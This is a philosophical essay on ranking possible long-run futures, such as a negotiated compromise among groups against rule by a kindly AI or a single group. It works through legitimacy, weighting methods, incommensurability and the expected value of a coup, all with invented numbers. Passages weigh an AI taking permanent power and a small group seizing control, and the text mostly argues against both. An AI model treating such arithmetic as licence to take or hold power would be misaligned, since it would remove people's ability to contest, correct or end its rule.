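The distinction is sound, but many small delegations can add up to a large one. Voters might keep the legal right to take back every task but no longer understand any of them well enough to do so. Trivedi and colleagues argue that people need skills, information and real engagement to exercise authority, not just a formal power to intervene.

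Handing over government itself by open vote raises further problems. If eight billion people voted and 90% chose to make an AI their permanent ruler, 800 million would have voted against it, and nobody born later would have had a vote. Hobbes thought people could authorise a sovereign with almost unlimited power as long as it protected them, while Locke denied that political authority could ever be absolute. Someone who accepts Locke's view can still allow a temporary handover that each generation may renew or end. The ruler would have to be unable to rig or ignore the vote to end it, so some force would have to stay outside the ruler's control.

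Whether the voters can still change the AI's goals also decides which of the two futures they have chosen. If they can, the AI may be a tool for running a compromise. If they can't, the goals it had on the day of the vote will settle the future, and the people who gave it those goals will dominate even though there was an election at the beginning.

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, object to handing some decisions to an AI even if it governs superbly. They argue that accountability is part of what governing is, so a human must remain answerable for certain decisions. They call ability without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency". Their argument counts at least as strongly against a human dictator, who may be answerable to nobody. An AI whose decisions courts could overturn might be more accountable than such a dictator.

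### Whether good results are enough

A consequentialist, who judges everything by its results, may think these distinctions matter only because of the effects of legitimacy. People who accept a government's right to rule are less likely to rebel. Open procedures also let them report problems that officials would otherwise miss, and Amartya Sen found that democracies prevent famines. These benefits are large, but a ruler with perfect surveillance and excellent AI might get peace and information without any right to rule. If that ruler's future were worth 0.8 and compromise 0.7, with peace and information already counted, a consequentialist would see no further reason to prefer compromise.

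The challenge goes further. Belief in a ruler's legitimacy can keep the peace even if it is false, so a convincing lie would be as good as a real right to rule. The philosophers Richard Arneson and Steven Wall accept part of this reasoning. They judge institutions by how closely they approach an ideal equal distribution, and would give up political equality if that brought society closer to the ideal overall.

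The main reply is that ruling people without the standing to do so wrongs them, and good results don't make up for the wrong. The stranger who manages your money may double it, but you can still object that nobody asked you. You might forgive the intrusion because of the profit, but that decision is yours. Rawls and Jeremy Waldron add that an argument from total benefits will convince only those who expect to gain. When B fills C's territory with happy minds, those minds benefit, while C's members lose their sanctuaries and their say in what happens there.

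This reply is strongest when the alternative to illegitimate rule is tolerable. If a plague or a weapon is about to kill everyone, few people would insist on a vote before someone acts. The philosopher Christopher Wellman argues that a state may coerce people partly because of the benefits this provides to others, just as a person can be obliged to help a stranger in danger. That could justify taking emergency powers to stop the weapon, but not keeping them afterwards or using them to decide whether distant galaxies should hold minds or sanctuaries. Most arguments that appeal to catastrophic risk to defend domination support only the emergency powers.

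Trivedi and colleagues raise another objection to any AI that would work out the best result and impose it. Democracies deliberately leave some disagreements about values open. A machine needs a precise goal to maximise, and any such goal favours some values over others, so the machine would settle questions that citizens had chosen to leave open. Even a correct decision lacks legitimacy if the people affected had no chance to contest it. Trivedi and colleagues therefore treat legitimacy as a limit on which solutions are acceptable, and refuse to weigh it against efficiency.

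They argue partly on practical grounds that people resist or withdraw from arrangements they regard as illegitimate until cooperation breaks down. That argument doesn't apply to a ruler whom nobody can resist. The argument about open disagreements doesn't depend on resistance, and it applies to some compromises as well as to dictators. If A, B and C permanently divide every galaxy among themselves, they also settle the question for everyone who comes later, including people in B's territory who would have come to share C's faith.

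Leaving a question open also has drawbacks. Farmers go on treating animals as if they don't matter morally while people debate whether they do. Some distant galaxies also drift out of reach during B and C's debate over how to use them. A society can limit these drawbacks by settling urgent matters provisionally. For example, it could ban the worst cruelty and let a few probes claim territory in trust for everyone. The trustees would need enough power to protect the territory, and their successors would have to be willing to give it up.

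## Combining the criteria into one ranking

A kindly ruler might do better than a compromise on value and stability but far worse on freedom and legitimacy. To rank the two overall, an assessor must decide how much each criterion counts. British officials face a smaller version of this problem when they choose between projects. They sometimes use multi-criteria decision analysis, scoring each option on several criteria and combining the scores.

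### Counting each thing once

Choosing criteria that overlap can distort a ranking. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) advises civil servants to score what they want to achieve, not the means of achieving it. If a crisis centre gets points for training capacity, it shouldn't also get points for its number of trainers, because hiring trainers is only one way to increase capacity. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, similarly accept something as a criterion only if it is a genuine way of being good or bad and is distinct from the other criteria.

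Freedom is especially easy to count twice. Free people may be happier and better at discovering what is good, and both effects belong in a future's score for value. A separate score for freedom should cover only what freedom is worth apart from its effects. Suppose a compromise has a value of 0.7 and a ruler's future 0.8, with all effects included. Someone who cares about freedom only for its effects should prefer the ruler's future. But if they give value 80% of the weight and freedom 20%, and score the compromise 1 for freedom and the ruler's future 0, they count freedom twice and rank the compromise first, by 0.76 to 0.64.

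The same applies to legitimacy. If a legitimate government is better because fewer people rebel against it, that benefit is already counted in the value of the future it governs. Scoring legitimacy separately makes sense only if you think illegitimate rule wrongs people regardless of its results.

Stability multiplies a future's value and isn't good in itself, so it doesn't need its own score. Its worth depends on how good the regime is, and the Government Analysis Function treats this kind of "it depends" as a warning that adding scores may be invalid. Scores can be added only if the amount of one criterion that people would give up for another doesn't depend on a third.

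### Methods that choose different winners

The remaining criteria are value, freedom and legitimacy. The table gives invented scores for three futures on each criterion, with value measured as expected value. The last column shows each future's value if things go as badly as they plausibly could.

| Future | Value | Freedom | Legitimacy | Value in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation with a right of exit | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
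| Sealed territories | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Kindly ruler | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1 |

The most familiar method is a weighted sum. With 60% of the weight on value and 20% on each of the other two criteria, the federation scores 0.72, the ruler 0.61 and the territories 0.60. With 80% on value and 10% on each of the others, the ruler comes first with 0.73 and the federation scores 0.66. The ruler overtakes the federation once value has more than about 72% of the weight. A weighted sum uses all the scores and makes people state how much of one criterion they would trade for another. But it also allows enough extra value to make up for any loss of freedom, which many people would reject.

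Each criterion's weight should reflect how much people care about the difference between the best and worst options available, not just how important the criterion sounds. Analysts call these "swing weights". Safety matters a great deal when a family buys a car, but if all the cars on offer are about equally safe, it should hardly affect the choice. Similarly, if every future under consideration leaves people rich, wealth should get little weight.

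Another method is to set a minimum that every option has to meet. Officials who follow the UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* drop any option that fails a critical requirement before they compare the rest. If futures need at least 0.5 for legitimacy, the ruler is excluded, and the sealed territories have the higher value of the two that remain. A minimum protects things that people think should not be traded for gains on other criteria. Its weakness is that a future scoring 0.49 is excluded however good it is otherwise, while the difference between 0.5 and 0.9 may not affect the ranking. If every future fails, the assessor needs another way to choose.

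With strict priority, the assessor compares futures on the most important criterion and looks at the next one only to break a tie. The federation therefore ranks above the single ruler's future if freedom comes first, but below it if happiness does. Nobody has to say how much happiness a unit of freedom is worth. However, if freedom comes first, even a tiny gain in it outweighs any loss of happiness, and because exact ties are rare, the lower criteria almost never matter. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) find such priorities highly implausible for many concepts that combine several criteria.

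A cautious assessor might choose the future with the best worst case, here the sealed territories. This has some appeal when mistakes could be permanent and nobody trusts the probabilities. But this rule ranks a future certain to be worth 0.01 above one that is worth 0.93 except for a one-in-a-billion chance of being worth nothing. The result also depends on which outcomes the assessor imagines, since one can imagine a hell arising under almost any arrangement.

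The same idea is more plausible when applied to groups than to possible outcomes. Dividing the distant units gives C 0.25, while a ruler from B who spares A gives C nothing. Anyone who prioritizes the worst-off group should therefore prefer the division, even though the average scores are the same.

The least controversial method is to rank one future above another only if it is better on at least one criterion and at least as good on all the others. None of the three futures beats another in this way, so the method leaves them unranked. The philosopher Ruth Chang objects even to this rule, arguing that adding pleasure to a life can make it worse by making it unbalanced. Hedden and Muñoz reply that if balance matters, it should be one of the criteria, and the more pleasurable life would then score worse on it.

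Every method of combining the criteria may have serious drawbacks. Perhaps people can say which of two futures is freer but not by how much, whereas they can say that one lasts twice as long as the other. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about combining scales this different when they have no common unit. Suppose a method always gives a complete and consistent ranking, isn't oversensitive to tiny changes in the scores, and gives the same result whichever numbers people use to express the same information. Khmelnitskaya showed that if the method also meets a few other plausible conditions, one set of criteria must determine the whole ranking, and the rest can't even break ties. *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* reports a related result for groups of people who judge options on several dimensions.

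Hedden and Nebel think the theorem relies on too strict a view of how measurement limits the ways of combining scores. They therefore still think overall judgements are possible, but doubt that one method will suit every case.

### Futures that nobody can rank

Two futures are incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates this with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, any small improvement to the legal career would make it the better choice, but it doesn't seem that it would.

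An assessor who can't choose between the federation and the kindly ruler can test whether the two futures are equal in the same way, by imagining one more happy planet under the ruler. If the extra planet settles the choice, the futures may have been equal, but if the assessor is still undecided, the futures were not equal.

Philosophers explain such cases differently. Some think one option is better but we don't know which. John Broome thinks "better than" is vague, much as "bald" is, so borderline cases have no definite answer. Chang thinks the options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. For example, Mozart and Michelangelo seem comparable in creativity, but calling them exactly equal would be odd.

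Having several values doesn't by itself make futures incommensurable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism*, James Griffin holds that people can rank very different goods on one scale even if those goods share no deeper value. Other philosophers rely on practical wisdom, the ability of an experienced and virtuous person to see what is best without a formula. But practical wisdom won't settle what to do with the galaxies if members of B and C each trust their own wise people.

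If some futures are incommensurable, the ranking is partial. An assessor might be sure that a compromise with joint uses is better than a plain division, and that a kind ruler is better than a cruel one, but unable to rank the division against the kind ruler. They can still reasonably pick any future that isn't worse than another available one.

This rule can leave a society worse off when it chooses more than once. It might give up a good compromise for a kindly ruler, and later give up the ruler for a compromise slightly worse than the first. The rule permits both steps if the society can't rank the ruler against either compromise. The society can avoid ending up worse off by refusing any future that is worse than one it has already given up.

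Someone who can't rank the two futures may still be able to rank policies. Suppose two policies each have a 50% chance of leading to compromise and a 50% chance of leading to a kindly ruler, but the first would make people slightly richer in either future. Caspar Hare's argument about risky choices supports choosing the first policy, even if the two policies would lead to opposite futures in any given circumstances.

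### The chance of passing a 50% threshold

Goldstein and Salib question whether people should aim for viatopia, MacAskill's term for a society on track for a near-best future. In their example, a small group with good morals could seize power and end democracy. This plan has a 20% chance of success, and success would produce a society with an expected value of 50% of the physically possible maximum. Keeping markets and democracy instead is certain to produce a society with an expected value of 45%.

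The illiberal plan is worth 0.2 × 50% = 10% in expectation, so the liberal plan is far better by expected value. But MacAskill's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* defines viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, and only the illiberal plan has any chance of reaching that threshold. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which plan a supporter of viatopia should choose, and they prefer to rank institutions by expected value without a threshold.

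The example shows that maximising the chance of passing a threshold can be a terrible rule, but it isn't clear that MacAskill accepts that rule. His definition concerns a society's expected value, so a society about to attempt the coup would score 10%, further from viatopia than the liberal society's 45%. It would become a viatopia only if the coup succeeded. Someone can also define a good place to aim for without endorsing every gamble that might lead there. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against a similar rule, Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", because many other ways of improving the future may have about as much expected value. This suggests that the paper wouldn't support the coup in this example.

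Under the definition, an "outcome" is a society's whole history, so someone who thinks that no future beginning with a coup could be near-best can count the coup against the illiberal plan. The definition also compares a society with the best feasible outcome, whereas Goldstein and Salib use the physically possible maximum. If the best feasible outcome were 80% of that maximum, the threshold would be 40% of the maximum, and the liberal plan would pass it.

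Goldstein and Salib also consider the case where the liberal plan is certain to reach only 15%. It would still have the higher expected value, but by a much smaller margin.

| | Liberal plan reaches 45% | Liberal plan reaches 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the illiberal plan | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of success at which the plans tie | 90% | 30% |
| Value left by a failed coup at which the plans tie | 44% | 6% |

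The last row matters because the 10% figure assumes that a failed coup leaves nothing of value. If the liberal society survived the attempt undamaged and still reached 15%, the illiberal plan would be worth (0.2 × 50%) + (0.8 × 15%) = 22%, which is more than the 15% expected without a coup. If the liberal society would reach 45%, the illiberal plan would be worth only 46%, even if a failed coup did no damage. The case against the coup at 15% therefore depends heavily on how much damage a failed attempt does.

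The lower figure is closer to MacAskill's estimate of under 10%. If a liberal future were worth 10%, the two plans would tie. The stronger objection to the coup is that assuming a 20% chance of such a good result is very generous. In the simplified version of Forethought's calculation, a random ruler's future was worth only about 2%. The plotters would probably say they aren't random, but plotters with bad morals would say the same thing.

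### How much risk of collapse a compromise can bear

The three-group example scored 0.93 for a compromise in which B and C use the distant units jointly, and 0.66 for a ruler from B or C who spares A's unit. These scores assume that the compromise lasts. Suppose it has a probability *c* of collapsing, and that a collapse is worth 0. The compromise is then worth 0.93 × (1 − *c*), and it ties with a ruler worth *D* when

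*c* = 1 − *D*/0.93

With unrounded scores, the compromise ranks above a ruler certain to spare A as long as the chance of collapse is below about 28%. If the ruler spares A only half the time, domination is worth 0.50 on average, and this threshold rises to about 46%. The table also shows what happens if joint uses are less successful, or if B and C simply divide the units.

| Type of compromise | Ruler surely spares A | Ruler spares A half the time | Ruler never spares A |
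|---|---|---|---|
| Joint uses give each group 90% (score 0.93) | 28% | 46% | 64% |
| Joint uses give each group 60% (score 0.70) | 6% | 29% | 53% |
| Plain division (score 0.66) | 0% | 25% | 50% |

The quality of joint uses matters about as much as the ruler's character. Someone who expects a reliably generous ruler and poor joint uses should worry about even a small chance of collapse.

The comparison also depends heavily on what follows the collapse. In the two-state model, a compromise collapses into domination, which may be worth more than nothing. If it always collapsed into rule by someone who spared A, the compromise could never be worth less than starting with such a ruler. If the new ruler spared A only half the time, a compromise with less than about a 62% chance of collapse would still be worth more than starting with a ruler who was sure to spare A. But if the collapse led to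 a war or a hell worth −1, that limit would fall to about 14%.

These figures assume that the judge thinks A, B and C are equally likely to have the right values. A judge who gave A a third of their confidence, B a half and C a sixth would still score the joint-use compromise at 0.93, but would score rule by B at 0.83 if B spared A. For this judge, an 11% chance that the compromise collapses would make the two options equally good. If the struggle to become ruler has a 15% chance of destroying everything, a judge with equal confidence in the three groups should tolerate a 39% chance that the compromise collapses, instead of 28%.

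### Adding a minimum standard

An assessor might add Pettit's standard of freedom, that nobody may have arbitrary power over others, which even a kindly ruler fails. If the assessor rejects every future designed to have a single ruler, compromise ranks first even when a 95% chance of collapse makes it worth less than 0.05, compared with 0.66 for the single ruler. Few people who care about freedom would want that result, since the compromise would probably not protect anyone's freedom for long.

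It makes more sense to ask how likely each future is to meet the standard. If the required chance is 60%, a compromise passes as long as its chance of collapse is no more than 40%, and the ruler never passes. The compromise therefore ranks first up to a 40% chance of collapse, instead of 28%. Requiring a 90% chance would give the same ranking as comparing scores alone. Both futures would fail once the chance of collapse was above 10%, and an assessor who then compared scores would prefer the compromise up to 28%.

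An assessor could instead give freedom a weight. For example, freedom as an end might get 20% of the weight, with a compromise scoring 1 for freedom while it lasts and rule by one group scoring 0. The compromise then stays ahead until its chance of collapse reaches about 44%. Unlike the minimum, a weight needs no sharp cutoff, but it lets a large enough difference in value outweigh the loss of freedom.

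A minimum standard can also rule out a compromise. If C's leaders seal their territory and dissidents can't leave, those leaders have the kind of power the standard forbids. Fixing this may lower the compromise's score only slightly. If B and C set aside one of their 99 units for people who want to leave, the average score falls from 0.927 to 0.921, and the chance of collapse the compromise can bear falls by about half a percentage point. Finding an enforcer who will keep the exit open is likely to be much harder than finding the space.

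A standard of legitimacy might allow some rulers, such as one people freely chose and can vote out, but that kind of rule is closer to compromise than to domination.

### Signs of an unsound ranking

Some mistakes can produce a confident ranking under any of these methods.

- The assessor compares the best version of one future with the worst version of the other. A compromise with joint uses looks almost three times as good as a ruler who spares nobody, at 0.93 to 0.33. A generous ruler looks far better than a compromise that is bound to collapse. Neither comparison shows which future is better in general, which depends on how likely each version is.
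- The assessor imagines that the ruler will share their values. To members of B, rule by their own group is worth 0.99 even if it spares A, and the joint-use compromise is worth only 0.89. But if B has three chances in four of winning power and the alternative is rule by C, trying to rule is worth just 0.74 to them, even if the contest does no damage.
- The assessor treats the status quo as neutral. Keeping present institutions is also a gamble on what they will become. If they have a 60% chance of leading to the joint-use compromise and a 40% chance of leading to a ruler who spares A, keeping them is worth about 0.82. A reform should have to beat that figure, but it shouldn't have to prove that it carries no risk when the status quo carries plenty.
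- The result depends on one guessed number. In an example from the UK government, one option leads another by 85 points to 78.5. Raising the weight of one criterion from 50% to 60%, and lowering two others by five points each, puts the second option ahead by 83 to 82.5. Anyone ranking long-run futures should vary each guess across its plausible range, and if the winner changes, say at what point it does.
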